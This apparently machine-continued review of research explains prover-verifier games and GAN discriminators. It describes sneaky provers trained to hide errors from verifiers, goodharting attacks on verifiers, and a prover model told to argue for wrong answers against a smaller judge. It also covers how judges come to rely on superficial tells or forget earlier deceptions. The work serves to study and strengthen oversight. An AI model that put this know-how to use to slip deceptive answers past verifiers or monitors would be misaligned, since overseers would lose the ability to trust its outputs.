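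| CGC | highly separable | highly separable |

In early rounds of SRC, the roles became easy to tell apart after a short period of training. The difference faded later, whereas under CGC it persisted throughout.

Over the rounds of training, the sneaky prover's errors became confined to smaller parts of otherwise sound solutions. One early sneaky solution that scored well with the verifier discusses the meaning of the word "lemonade" and speculates about pressure from the seller's relatives before reaching its wrong answer. One from late in round 3 works neatly through a firewood problem but claims that November has 11 days. Kirchner and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to rate small portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the lowest-rated portion of each solution stayed poor.

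Kirchner and colleagues hypothesize that once a very small model can tell the roles apart perfectly, more solutions from those roles no longer make the verifier more robust. The data would also fit other explanations. They recommend that designers of such games check whether their training encourages the roles to separate early.

The size of the classifier affects what the AUC means. Since one role is mostly right and the other mostly wrong, a classifier that could do the maths could separate them without using any tell. A very small classifier probably can't do this, so a high AUC suggests that it used surface features. But some surface features are evidence of error. For example, a solution that digresses into the seller's family life is more likely to be wrong, whichever role wrote it.

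A low AUC is harder to interpret, because it shows only that a very small classifier with little data found no difference. The verifier is presumably larger and has more data, so it might still find one. In the studies of writing style described earlier, classifiers could identify language models even after researchers had removed the most obvious marks.

Low separability could also be a result of the verifier's robustness rather than its cause. When a verifier is hard to fool, the sneaky prover gets little reward for its wrong answers, and under SRC it may keep writing solutions similar to the helpful ones for longer. In the later SRC rounds, the sneaky prover did need more steps before its accuracy fell below 10%. If many of its answers were still correct, a small classifier would struggle to tell the roles apart. Measuring the AUC only on incorrect solutions would help settle this, because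 correctness could not then distinguish the roles.

### How robust the verifiers became

The simplest measure of robustness during training is how many steps the sneaky prover needs to find incorrect solutions that score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. This number rose from round to round under SRC, but under CGC it fell between rounds 1 and 3 and increased only from round 5. So progress was uneven in the runs where separability persisted, as the hypothesis predicts.

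But this compares only two rewards, which differ in more than their effect on style. Kirchner and colleagues also tuned the proportions of solutions from earlier rounds only for SRC, by checking whether robustness increased, and then used the same proportions for CGC. They acknowledge that CGC might have done better with its own settings or with more rounds.

The step count is also hard to interpret because the sneaky prover shares its weights with the helpful one, so a slow attack might mean that training one role was interfering with the other. To rule this out, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers, with only the sneaky role, to attack verifiers from five rounds of SRC training. They used three rewards: SRC, CGC, and the verifier's score alone. They call the last one goodharting, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.

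An SRC or CGC attack counted as successful once 95% of the attacker's solutions were incorrect and the incorrect ones scored as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct solutions. A goodharting attack counted as successful once the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%. All three kinds of attack took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds.

These attacks are the best evidence in the paper that its verifiers learned more than a tell. If a verifier relied on a stock phrase, reinforcement learning would soon teach the attacker to drop it. An attack that takes thousands of steps suggests the verifier relies on something harder to fake, or at least on a tell that is hard to drop. The attackers came from the same model family as the provers in the verifier's data, so both may have shared some tells that were hard to drop. Kirchner and colleagues don't claim robustness to other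 families and describe their attacks as far from complete.

The verifier's size made a large difference. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack after round 0, for the full 8,000 steps, while one with a thousandth remained open to SRC and goodharting attacks until round 4. This may be because larger verifiers are better at checking the work and so have less need of a tell. But a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, and the helpful prover's solutions ended up accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself, though they can't rule out poor training settings.

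The paper doesn't report any such attacks on verifiers trained under CGC, though these verifiers were the most likely to have learned a tell and the attacks would have exposed it. The comparison between rewards depends on step counts from training, and each count comes from a different prover trained under a different reward.

Kirchner and colleagues also do not report how accurate their verifiers were on role-misaligned answers, where a verifier that relied entirely on role would nearly always be wrong. The labels already existed, so this would have been a direct test requiring little extra work.

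The closest test in the paper uses only the helpful prover. For each problem, Kirchner and colleagues collected equal numbers of its correct and incorrect solutions and checked whether the verifier gave the highest score to a correct one. Because every solution came from a prover in the same role, a verifier that relied only on role would pick a correct solution about half the time. Performance improved over the rounds, which suggests that the SRC verifiers had learned something about correctness.

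The verifier may not account for all of the improvement. Kirchner and colleagues paired each round's verifier with the helpful prover from the same round, so both changed at once, and the helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to check. The researchers hired 75 people to judge solutions within 45 seconds each and didn't tell them whether their judgements were right. These people judged helpful solutions from later rounds faster and more accurately. They hadn't trained on either role, so they can't have improved by learning tells that way. Training therefore changed the solutions in a useful way, but a verifier could also score better simply because its task had become easier.

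### Training without roles

Kirchner and colleagues also tried removing the roles. They trained a single prover with the verifier's score as its reward, whether or not its solutions were correct, until its accuracy fell below 20%. They then took equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from snapshots throughout the run and added them to the next verifier's training data.

With only one role, a verifier can't learn to distinguish a helpful prover from a sneaky one. These verifiers still didn't become robust across the board, which suggests that separability between roles wasn't the only obstacle. Later provers generally took longer to exploit their verifiers, with some setbacks for one verifier size. But when Kirchner and colleagues attacked these verifiers with provers trained under SRC or CGC, robustness improved in some cases and not in others.

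Dropping the roles doesn't necessarily remove every tell. The prover's solutions are mostly correct in early snapshots and mostly incorrect in late ones. Unless each snapshot contributes equal numbers of both, the verifier could learn to treat the writing style of late training as a sign that a solution is wrong. A verifier may also learn to spot the real errors this prover tends to make but miss other kinds, which would be a result of narrow training rather than a tell.

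### The earlier tests with frozen verifiers

Anil and colleagues had already warned in 2021 that a verifier's accuracy during training is a poor measure of success, because the verifier might be detecting the prover's "tell" (spurious features of its messages that correlate with the labels) instead of checking the proof.

The researchers designed their tests with frozen verifiers to rule out the possibility that the verifiers had learned the prover's tells instead of tracking truth. They optimised the prover's messages directly, which was possible because the messages are lists of numbers, and they also tried training the prover further. Either way, a tell from the original prover should stop working, because the optimisation can remove it.

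In one of their two tasks, the prover sees a bit, 0 or 1, and always tries to make the verifier answer 1. It can send one of 16 tokens, but it can't send the token "1" when the bit is 0, or "0" when the bit is 1. The other 14 tokens are available in both cases. At first, the verifier learned that "0" means the bit is 0, which gave the prover a reason to send something else. After about 400 training steps, the verifier had learned to answer 1 only when it received the token "1", which the prover can't send when the bit is 0.

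In the attacks, the frozen verifiers had a precision of 1.0 on this task, meaning every "yes" they gave was correct. On the task of finding a plus sign, their precision was 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against optimised messages. Verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers had a precision of 0.0 in all four tests. Recall, the share of true "yes" cases that the verifier accepted, was 1.0 for both kinds of verifier.

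These results are cleaner than those of Kirchner and colleagues, partly because the tasks are much easier to verify. The attacks were also more thorough. Anil and colleagues could use the gradient of the acceptance score to adjust the message directly. Written solutions consist of discrete tokens, so Kirchner and colleagues had to rely on reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce solutions the attacker happens to produce. Anil and colleagues still caution that their verifiers may accept some false proofs that are hard to find.

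### What later games add

There seems to be no published replication of the separability measurements under both rewards. The closest later support is *Prover-Verifier Games for AI Control*, which reports that a verifier in the standard game can tell the provers apart by stylistic cues, and that solutions relying on these cues do not transfer to out-of-distribution tests.

Kirchner and colleagues had found that training a prover to write checkable solutions made it less accurate than training it only to be correct. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to solve this problem by splitting the work between two models. They first train a solver to find correct answers, then freeze it and train a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier can check them. In the faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, while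 in the sneaky role it is given the true answer and must argue for a different one.

The solver, based on Llama 2, answered 57.0% of test problems correctly. The faithful translator scored 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained in Kim and Lee's version of the original game. The sneaky translator took more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, which Kim and Lee take as a sign that the verifier had become more robust.

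The split also weakens the link between role and correctness, although this wasn't its purpose. Faithful translations repeat the solver's mistakes, so if the test results are typical, about 43% of them are wrong. If sneaky translations are always wrong, a verifier that accepts every faithful translation and rejects every sneaky one is right about 78% of the time, well below the 95% in the example above. To do better, it has to identify which faithful translations are wrong. But signs of the sneaky role would still be an excellent reason to reject a translation, so the verifier could learn that tell.

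Two samples from the paper show what such a tell might look like. Before training, one sneaky translation ended with "I'm sure the verifier will be absolutely convinced!" That line was gone by round 8. The problem asks how many books a library lent in total over two days, 42 on the first and 126 on the second. The faithful and sneaky translations both calculate these two numbers correctly. The faithful one then gives the right total, 168, and the sneaky one gives 126. Neither shows any working for this final step, which matters most, though they still open with different greetings. One example can't establish a pattern, but a classifier trained on many such pairs could quickly show whether the openings identify the role.

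Kim and Lee don't report such a classifier, or a test of their verifiers against unfamiliar provers, which makes one of their results hard to interpret. They stopped their reproduction of the original game in round 4 because the sneaky prover still hadn't matched the helpful prover's scores after eight passes through the data. The verifier may have become good at checking solutions, or it may have learned a tell that the sneaky prover never dropped. The reproduction also can't establish what happened at OpenAI, because it used different models, prompts, verifier loss and training algorithm, and its sneaky prover knew the correct answer.

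Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) set up the game differently in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, using code. GPT-4o-mini verifiers exchanged messages with GPT-4o provers, then decided whether a Python program met its specification. They trained both models over eight rounds and, like Kirchner and colleagues, restarted each round from the original weights and used all the earlier data. The two best protocols raised accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone.

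Each problem had two programs, and GPT-4o-mini had inserted a subtle bug into one of them. The median bug took seven character edits, and Hammond and Adam-Day checked that each bug made the program fail a test. This guarantees that the labels are right, but because the same model wrote every bug, a verifier could in principle learn to spot GPT-4o-mini's edits without understanding why they break the program. Testing verifiers on bugs written by people would help check for this.

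The same risk arises when models learn to judge individual steps of reasoning. In *SPC* (2025), a sneaky generator turns correct steps into subtly incorrect ones, and a critic earns a reward for judging steps accurately. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar contest between a generator that corrupts steps and a reward model that judges them. If most of the incorrect steps come from the generator and most of the correct ones from another model, which model wrote a step will again predict whether it is labeled correct.

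A frozen verifier avoids this risk. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tested an unchanged Claude Haiku 4.5 against a Claude Sonnet 4.6 prover that had the correct answers to difficult science questions but argued for wrong ones. The verifier accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of 198 runs. When the prover was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, the rate was 9.1%. Because the verifier wasn't trained during the experiment, these low rates can't come from training on this prover's deceptions. But the prover was following instructions and hadn't trained against the verifier, so the test was much easier for the verifier than the attacks by Kirchner and colleagues. According to the paper, the rates cover only these two strategies, not every prover that might adapt to the verifier.

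## How discriminators change as their opponent improves

Kirchner and colleagues trained every verifier afresh, so their results can't show what happens to a judge that keeps learning from one opponent for a long time. GAN discriminators routinely train this way, sometimes for a million steps. Researchers who studied them between about 2016 and 2021, mostly on images and simulated robots, found that a discriminator can come to rely on incidental differences, lose its ability to reject earlier fakes, and memorise its training examples. Discriminators learn from labels that record where an example came from, so applying these findings to a judge of correctness requires a further argument.

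### Incidental differences gain weight

In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an agent such as a robot arm learns a task from an expert's recorded demonstrations, without a hand-written definition of success. A discriminator sees images of the demonstrations and of the agent's attempts, and outputs the probability $D(s)$ that an image $s$ came from the expert. The agent's reward is $-\log(1 - D(s))$, which increases as its attempts look more like the expert's.

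The best possible discriminator compares how common an image is among the expert's and the agent's. Suppose an image consists of some behaviour $b$, such as a gripper holding a block, and some surroundings $c$, such as the lighting, and that the two are independent within each source. The discriminator's odds are then

$$\frac{D^*(s)}{1 - D^*(s)} = \frac{p_E(b)}{p_A(b)} \times \frac{p_E(c)}{p_A(c)}$$

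where $p_E$ and $p_A$ are the probabilities for the expert and the agent. Early in training, a lifted block might be 20 times as common in the demonstrations as in the agent's attempts, and a bright image only 1.5 times as common. The reward then depends mostly on lifting. Once the agent lifts the block as often as the expert does, the first ratio is 1. The brightness ratio is still 1.5, but it is now the only thing that affects the reward, and the agent can't change the lighting.

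Żołna, Reed and colleagues showed that this happens in practice in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019). They used two simulated robot arms and began with four tasks: lifting a block, stacking, stacking with a banana, and inserting a block. People steered the arms to record 100 demonstrations of each task. The true score was one point for each step at which the task was solved, up to 200 per attempt, and the imitating agents never received it.

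Standard GAIL failed on these tasks, even though the researchers hadn't deliberately added any differences between expert and agent. They concluded that its discriminators had found less obvious differences, such as the positions of irrelevant objects in the demonstrations.

One of their remedies tests the explanation fairly directly. They ended the agent's attempts once the discriminator's scores had stayed high for ten steps in a row. This kept successful behaviour rare in the agent's data, so the discriminator could still use success to recognise the expert. If the discriminator comes to rely on incidental features because the agent has become too good, ending attempts early should help, and it did. On three tasks, ending attempts according to the true reward worked even better.

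Early stopping wasn't enough once the incidental differences were larger. Żołna and colleagues gave the expert's gripper a different colour from the agent's, to imitate the scratches and wear that change a real robot's appearance. GAIL with early stopping then did worse at lifting. In another experiment, they left the gripper unchanged and added two irrelevant blocks, one blue and one green. The score of GAIL with early stopping fell from about 165 to about 30.

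With the extra blocks, the discriminators reached perfect accuracy by memorising the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. To check this, the researchers started the agent's training attempts from positions taken from the demonstrations, so that positions could no longer reliably identify the expert. GAIL with early stopping then performed much better.

Their own method, TRAIL, adds a constraint to the discriminator. The developers collect two sets of images, one from the expert and one from the agent, that contain no information about how well either performs the task. The first ten frames of each attempt will do, because hardly anything has happened yet. If the discriminator can tell these frames apart, it must be using something irrelevant. It is therefore trained to maximise

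$$G(s_E, s_A) - \mathbf{1}\left[\text{acc}(\hat{s}_E, \hat{s}_A) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}\right] G(\hat{s}_E, \hat{s}_A)$$

Here $G$ is the usual GAIL objective, which is high when the discriminator separates expert from agent. The images $s_E$ and $s_A$ come from whole attempts, and $\hat{s}_E$ and $\hat{s}_A$ come from the early frames. The second term applies only while accuracy on the early frames is at least one half, and it pushes the discriminator to unlearn whatever separates expert from agent in those frames. The early frames show the blocks' starting positions and the gripper's colour.

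TRAIL matched the expert on all four original tasks. It outperformed the expert at lifting with the mismatched gripper and with the added blocks, where it scored about 180. Replacing the early frames with images of a robot moving at random worked about equally well.

Żołna and colleagues also simulated complete reliance on an incidental feature, using a reward of 1 for the expert's images and 0 for the agent's, whatever the agent did. The agent could still learn a little because its training data included expert demonstrations. It scored roughly half as much as TRAIL on plain lifting and less than 5 points with the added blocks. A judge can therefore identify the source of every image correctly and still give an almost useless reward.

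The constraint requires developers to know which images carry no task information. Performance gradually declined when the constraint used more than the first 20 frames, presumably because later frames show some of the task. With a written solution, it is less obvious which part carries no information about whether it is correct.

### When errors become harder to see

The argument doesn't transfer directly to a verifier, because a sneaky prover's solutions stay wrong however closely they resemble correct ones. But the visible evidence that they are wrong can disappear.

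As the prover learns to hide its errors, a fixed check catches fewer of them, and a tell that was once too weak to change the judge's verdict can come to determine it. Suppose half the answers are false, and a phrase appears in 60% of false answers and 20% of true ones. Its likelihood ratio is 3 when present and ½ when absent. A check flags 10% of true answers and, at first, 80% of false ones. Assume that the phrase and the check's flags are independent among true answers and among false ones, and that the prover keeps using the phrase at the same rate. The last column below shows what happens when the judge evaluates a careless new deceiver that never uses the phrase and whose errors the check would flag 80% of the time.

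| False answers flagged by the check | Most accurate rule | Accuracy against the current prover | False answers accepted from the new deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | reject if flagged | 85% | 20% |
| 30% | reject if flagged or the phrase is present | 72% | 20% |
| 15% | reject if the phrase is present | 70% | 100% |

The tell is equally informative in all three rows. In the last row, a flag has a ratio of only 1.5, which is too low to outweigh the missing phrase. As a result, after training against a subtle deceiver, the judge accepts a clumsy deceiver's answers even when they contain errors it could have caught at the start.

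This result is hypothetical, and there are two reasons to doubt it. First, a prover writes every word the verifier reads, whereas a robot can't choose its lighting. Żołna and colleagues suggest that incidental features may be a worse problem for robots than for image generators, which control the whole picture. Second, a prover may drop its phrase with enough training. In the better of OpenAI's two setups, the roles did become harder to tell apart over the rounds.

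The last row also assumes that developers train the judge only on the current prover's answers and discard those from earlier rounds, as many GAN developers do with old samples. If they kept training the judge on the earlier, clumsier answers too, the check would remain useful.

### Why discriminators forget

In ordinary GAN training, each discriminator update uses real samples and samples from the current generator, but none from earlier generators. If the weights that used to reject those earlier samples are useful for something else, training will change them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it affects neural networks in general when they learn one task after another.

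In *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018) treat every version of the generator as a new task for the discriminator. They trained a small GAN on points from eight clusters arranged in a circle. The generator put nearly all of its samples in one place, a failure known as mode collapse. The discriminator learned to reject that area, and the generator moved its samples elsewhere. By step 3,500, the discriminator classified the fakes from step 3,000 as real. The generator kept moving its samples around the circle and never covered all eight clusters.

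In *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2018) describe the same circling, with the generator eventually returning to the cluster where it began. This suggests that the discriminator no longer rejects everything it once learned to reject.

The Dirac GAN is an even smaller example that shows each step. All the real data sit at the single point 0, and the generator produces a single point $\theta$. The discriminator has one parameter, the slope $\psi$, and gives a point $x$ the score $D(x) = \psi x$, where a higher score means "more real". The real point therefore always scores 0.

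The discriminator's loss is the fake's score minus the real point's, which is $\psi\theta$. The generator's loss is $-\psi\theta$. If both follow their gradients in very small steps, they move according to

$$\frac{d\psi}{dt} = -\theta, \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = \psi$$

These equations keep $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ constant, so the pair goes round in a circle and never reaches the solution $\theta = \psi = 0$. If the fake starts at 0.5 and the slope at 0, one cycle looks like this:

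| Point in the cycle | Current fake $\theta$ | Slope $\psi$ | Score of an old fake at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| one quarter | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| half | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| three quarters | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| end | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

After a quarter of the cycle, the discriminator correctly scores the old fake below the real point. The generator's output now matches the real point at 0, but the discriminator's slope is at its steepest, so the generator moves past 0 into negative numbers. The discriminator can only reject these by tilting the other way. By three quarters of the cycle, it scores the old fake above the real point, and the generator returns to the old fake.

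Adding the old fake at 0.5 to the training data doesn't help this discriminator, because a straight line through 0 can't score both 0.5 and −0.5 below 0. If the loss averages over the old fake and the current one, the slope changes at the rate $-(\theta + 0.5)/2$, and the generator cycles around $\theta = -0.5$ instead of the correct value.

A slightly larger discriminator can score every fake below the real point, wherever the fake is. Thanh-Tung and Tran used a network with two hidden units, which can represent a peak at the real point, 0, such as $D(x) = -|x|$. However, they prove that if the network trains only on the current fake, the best setting of its weights still slopes in one direction. For a fake at 0.5, and units that pass on positive inputs and block negative ones, the best one-sided setting scores the fake 1 below the real point. The peak scores it only 0.5 below, because it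 uses one of its two units on the side with no fake.

Thanh-Tung and Tran trained this network on one old fake and the current one, which were on opposite sides of 0. By the tenth step, the network had formed a peak at 0. The generator then settled close to the real point, with small fluctuations that they attribute to a large learning rate. So replaying the old fake helped, but only with a judge that could represent a rule covering both fakes.

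### Tests of forgetting in larger networks

The same pattern appeared with images of handwritten digits. Thanh-Tung and Tran kept a few fake images from early in training and scored them again up to step 200,000. A standard discriminator's scores for these images varied as if at random. After they added a penalty that flattens the discriminator's scores between real and fake images, the old fakes consistently scored below 0.5. The penalty encourages the discriminator's scores to peak around each real image, which lets it reject both old and new fakes without storing old images.

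Chen, Lucic and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Supervised GANs via Auxiliary Rotation Loss*, tested forgetting by training an ordinary image classifier to pick out one of ten classes, such as one kind of animal, for 1,000 steps before switching to the next class. Accuracy fell sharply at each switch, to almost the 50% expected from guessing according to *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting* (Chen, Zhai and Houlsby, 2018), a shorter version of the work. After ten classes the sequence started again, and the classifier did no better the second time.

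This test probably exaggerates how much a GAN's discriminator forgets. In the test, the correct label for a cat image changes from "yes" to "no" when the target changes from cats to dogs, so the classifier has to unlearn some of its earlier answers. In a GAN, a fake image stays fake, so the discriminator could in principle keep everything it has learned.

The second test used an actual discriminator. Every 100,000 steps, Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on its internal features to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Accuracy rose for the first 500,000 steps and then fell, so the discriminator had learned information about what was in the pictures and later lost it. Training also became unstable around the same time, so the forgetting may have been a result of the instability as well as a cause.

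To remedy this, they also trained the discriminator to predict whether a real image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This task requires some grasp of what the image shows, and it stays the same however the generator changes. After a million steps, a classifier using the final layer's features reached 38.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 7.4% without the rotation task. In the toy test with ten classes, adding the rotation task made accuracy improve from one cycle to the next.

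### Buffers of old fakes

A more direct way to prevent forgetting is to keep training the discriminator on old fakes. Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016) did this in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, which describes a system built at Apple to make computer-generated pictures of eyes look more realistic. They reasoned that an image from any stage of training is still a fake, so the discriminator should be able to reject all of them. Half of the fakes in every batch came from the current network and half from a buffer of earlier fakes. After each step, new images replaced a random part of the buffer.

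A buffer of fixed size also forgets, only more slowly. If it holds $B$ images and each step replaces $b/2$ of them, an image survives $k$ steps with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{b}{2B}\right)^k$$

If 50 of 10,000 stored images are replaced at each step, half of the images present at any given moment are gone after about 139 steps. That much history may be enough to stop the small oscillations of the Dirac GAN, but not to stop a generator from returning to an old way of fooling the discriminator after 100,000 steps.

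Larger buffers last longer but take up more space, and Thanh-Tung and Tran point out that the number of samples needed to represent a distribution grows exponentially with its dimension. Liang and colleagues avoid storing samples by penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for rejecting earlier fakes. They had to let this penalty fade over time because it could otherwise tie the discriminator to what it learned at the start, when it was still poor at telling real samples from fakes. They report better generated images and captions.

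The largest study of these choices is *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* by Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), who trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks. They found that the discriminator should draw the agent's examples from as large a buffer as possible. This fits the forgetting explanation, although a larger buffer also provides more varied data.

Variety in the training data could help keep a discriminator from relying on incidental features. Ovinnikov and Buhmann treat data from different stages of training as different settings, and penalise the discriminator for relying on features whose link to the label changes between them. For a GAIL agent trained with stored data on a simulated four-legged robot, the penalty raised the average score from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304. The results in a simple navigation task were more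 mixed than the paper suggests. For example, GAIL without the penalty did best when the discriminator was updated twice per round.

### Forgetting in judges of correctness

A verifier that developers keep updating on only the latest solutions could forget in the same way, because forgetting doesn't depend on what the labels mean. If a sneaky prover swaps one tell for another, the weights that detected the old tell may drift while the verifier learns the new one. If they do, the prover can go back to the old tell.

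Correctness labels offer some protection. Redoing the arithmetic exposes a wrong sum whichever prover wrote it, much as the peak at 0 rejects fakes on both sides. Like the rotation task, this check doesn't change with the opponent. Once a verifier has learned it, training puts little pressure on the verifier to unlearn it, because it remains useful in every round. But the verifier has to learn the check first, and it may never do so if a tell already gives it a low loss.

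Kirchner and colleagues started each verifier afresh, so no weights could drift from one round to the next, and used replay to keep earlier provers' outputs in the training data. Anthropic's debate judge is closer to a GAN discriminator because one set of weights received all the updates, though 50 steps is a very short run by GAN standards.

Replay can also make a tell less useful. Imagine five rounds, each with its own stock phrase, in which half the answers are false. In each round, that round's phrase appears in 98% of false answers and 2% of true ones, while the other rounds' phrases appear in 2% of all answers. A check flags 80% of false answers and 10% of true ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favor of the answer being false. Within a single round, the absence of that round's phrase has a ratio of about 1/49, so the judge accepts an answer without the phrase even if the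 check flags it.

When all five rounds are mixed, the absence of any one phrase is weak evidence that an answer is true, because four fifths of the false answers come from other rounds. For a judge that has learned only one phrase, the ratio is 0.80, so a flagged answer without that phrase has odds of 6.4 to 1 of being false, and the judge rejects it. But a judge that has learned all five phrases detects that none is present, which again has a ratio of about 1/49, and it accepts the answer. Replay therefore helps most when learning one check is easier than learning every old tell. For a large model with thousands of stored solutions per round, learning all the tells may not be difficult.

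Either judge would do well on stored outputs from the five old provers. Replay protects against an opponent that returns to an old habit, which is the problem GAN researchers wanted to solve. It doesn't address a deceiver with none of the old habits.

### Memorising the training examples

A discriminator can also overfit to particular examples. In a GAN, the generator keeps producing new fakes, but the set of real images is fixed, so the discriminator sees each one repeatedly. If the set is small, the discriminator can memorise it and treat everything else as fake. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) found in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* that this typically causes training to break down.

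They used two measures to detect it, which *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, sets out as follows:

$$r_v = \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{seen}} - \bar{D}_{\text{held}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{seen}} - \bar{D}_{\text{fake}}}, \qquad r_t = P(D_{\text{seen}} > 0) - P(D_{\text{seen}} < 0)$$

The first, $r_v$, compares the discriminator's average scores, marked with a bar, on three groups of images: real ones it trained on ("seen"), real ones held back from training ("held"), and generated ones ("fake"). For example, if the training images average 2 and the generated ones −2, a held-back average of 1.8 gives an $r_v$ of 0.05, which means the discriminator scores unfamiliar real images much like familiar ones. A held-back average of −1.6 gives an $r_v$ of 0.9, which means it scores them almost like fakes.

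The second measure is the share of training images with a positive score minus the share with a negative one, so it reaches 1 when the discriminator gives them all a positive score. It requires no held-out images.

Karras and colleagues used these measures to control how heavily they distorted the images. The discriminator saw only images that had passed through a series of 18 possible transformations, each applied with probability $p$. They raised $p$ when the measure of overfitting rose. The method gave good results with a few thousand training images, and often matched StyleGAN2, a leading generator of the time, with about a tenth of the images.

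Memorising training examples is different from learning a tell. Suppose a generator leaves a faint grid in all its pictures and the discriminator has learned to look for it. The held-back real images have no grid either, so they score as high as the training images and $r_v$ is close to 0. But $r_t$ is 1, because every real image gets a positive score. So $r_t$ can't distinguish a discriminator that has memorised its data from one that has found a reliable tell. The other measure, $r_v$, can detect memorising, but a low value doesn't rule out a tell.

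Both problems occurred in the robot experiments. Żołna and colleagues recorded 25 extra demonstrations of lifting with the added blocks. The discriminator from GAIL with early stopping scored its training demonstrations near 1 but the new ones below 0.5, misclassifying them as the agent's behaviour, because it had memorised block positions. The new demonstrations would not have revealed reliance on the gripper's colour, because the expert's gripper would have had the same colour in them. TRAIL's discriminator gave similar scores to old and new demonstrations.

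General remedies for overfitting didn't solve the problem of the added blocks. Random changes to brightness, cropping and rotation raised the score of GAIL with early stopping only from about 5 to about 30. Żołna and colleagues explain that the discriminator needs the blocks' positions to recognise a successful lift, so no general restriction can hide only the irrelevant blocks. TRAIL's constraint wasn't enough on its own either, as TRAIL scored about 10 without the random changes and about 180 with them.

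The source of the examples also seems to matter. Orsini and colleagues found that discriminators needed more regularisation with demonstrations by people than with demonstrations by trained agents. They suggest that human quirks are easier to overfit, though they had human data for only two tasks.

A verifier can also memorise answers. If it sees many solutions to the same problem, it can learn that the answer is 168 and reject any solution that ends with another number. This works on that problem whoever wrote the solution, but it doesn't help with other problems. A tell, by contrast, works on new problems but fails with new deceivers. Kirchner and colleagues trained provers and verifiers on different problems, so a memorised answer couldn't have helped a verifier against the prover it faced.

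Memorising could do more damage when combined with a tell. In the earlier example with 1,000 solutions from each role, judging by role alone gives the correct verdict on 1,900 of the 2,000 solutions. Only the other 100 penalise a verifier for relying on role. A large verifier could memorise those 100 and get every training label right without learning any mathematics. It would still be right about 95% of the time on the same prover's solutions to new problems.

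## How trained judges fare against deceivers they have not met

A verifier that judges by role and has memorised the exceptions still does well on new problems from its usual prover, so only a different prover can expose it. Cross-play tests for this by pairing a judge with opponents it did not train with. Most of the evidence comes from GAN discriminators, detectors of generated images, and critics that check mathematical reasoning. The results range from good transfer to accuracy no better than guessing.

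### A tournament between discriminators and generators

In each match of Olsson and colleagues' tournament, one discriminator judged a batch of images from one generator and a batch of real photographs of house numbers. The generator scored a point for every image the discriminator got wrong, real or generated, so a discriminator couldn't win by calling everything fake. A win rate of 0.5 meant that the discriminator did no better than guessing. Glicko2, a rating system used in chess, turned the results into a skill score for each player, with more credit for beating a strong opponent.

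The contest included 20 generator checkpoints and 20 discriminator checkpoints from each of three GANs, saved at different points in training. It included only the generators from two more GANs, because their discriminators needed a class label with every image. The last model, PixelCNN++, builds an image one pixel at a time and has no discriminator.

The ratings mostly agreed with Fréchet distance, a standard measure of how closely generated images match real ones in their overall statistics. The discriminators ranked PixelCNN++ where Fréchet distance did, even though its faults were new to them. Its images tend to be blurry, whereas those of two of the GANs tend to be wobbly. The discriminators must therefore respond to image quality and not only to which generator made an image.

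But a discriminator can rank unfamiliar generators correctly and still accept many of their fakes. For example, it might reject 99% of its own generator's images, but only 70% of those from a poor unfamiliar generator and 60% of those from a good one. The ratings also combine the judgments of 60 discriminators, which can hide one discriminator's blind spot. Real images were rated only slightly above the best generators, and Olsson and colleagues suspect that these discriminators were not very discerning.

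Olsson and colleagues trained a GAN on a toy task, copying a Gaussian distribution. The generator mastered the task by about step 8,000, and discriminators from later steps gave no useful judgements, even of samples from much earlier generators.

This probably happens because, once a generator matches the data, training only pushes the discriminator's output towards ½ on the samples that the generator and the data share. Bad samples from earlier generators lie elsewhere, where training no longer constrains the output. Any ability the discriminator had to recognize them can therefore fade, as in other cases of forgetting.

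Discriminators from a Chekhov GAN avoided this failure and could still judge poor samples after their own generator had become nearly perfect. This type of GAN trains each player against several past versions of its opponent. Olsson and colleagues used ten, chosen by reservoir sampling, which gives every past version the same chance of being included. The poor samples came from the ordinary GAN's generators, so this was cross-play between two training runs, though both runs had the same simple task.

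### Samples unlike anything in training

Olsson and colleagues also tested the discriminators on real photographs damaged in six ways, each at nine strengths. If the discriminators had measured how far an image was from a real one, their ratings would have fallen steadily as the damage increased.

The discriminators' ratings fell as the images got darker, and to a lesser extent as they got lighter. But they gave extremely low ratings to images with even a little random noise, and slightly higher ones to images with a lot. Blur made little difference. A few small black rectangles lowered the rating, but when rectangles covered most or all of the picture, the discriminators penalised it only slightly more than a lightened photograph.

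Olsson and colleagues offer tentative explanations for some of these results, though not for why heavy noise scored better than moderate noise. Generators often produce noisy images early in training, so the discriminators had learned to treat noise as a strong sign of a fake. Many real photographs of house numbers are blurry. The rectangles have sharp edges, which may be more typical of real images than of generated ones. If these explanations are right, the discriminators had learned to recognize their opponents' mistakes, which had never included covering the house number with black rectangles.

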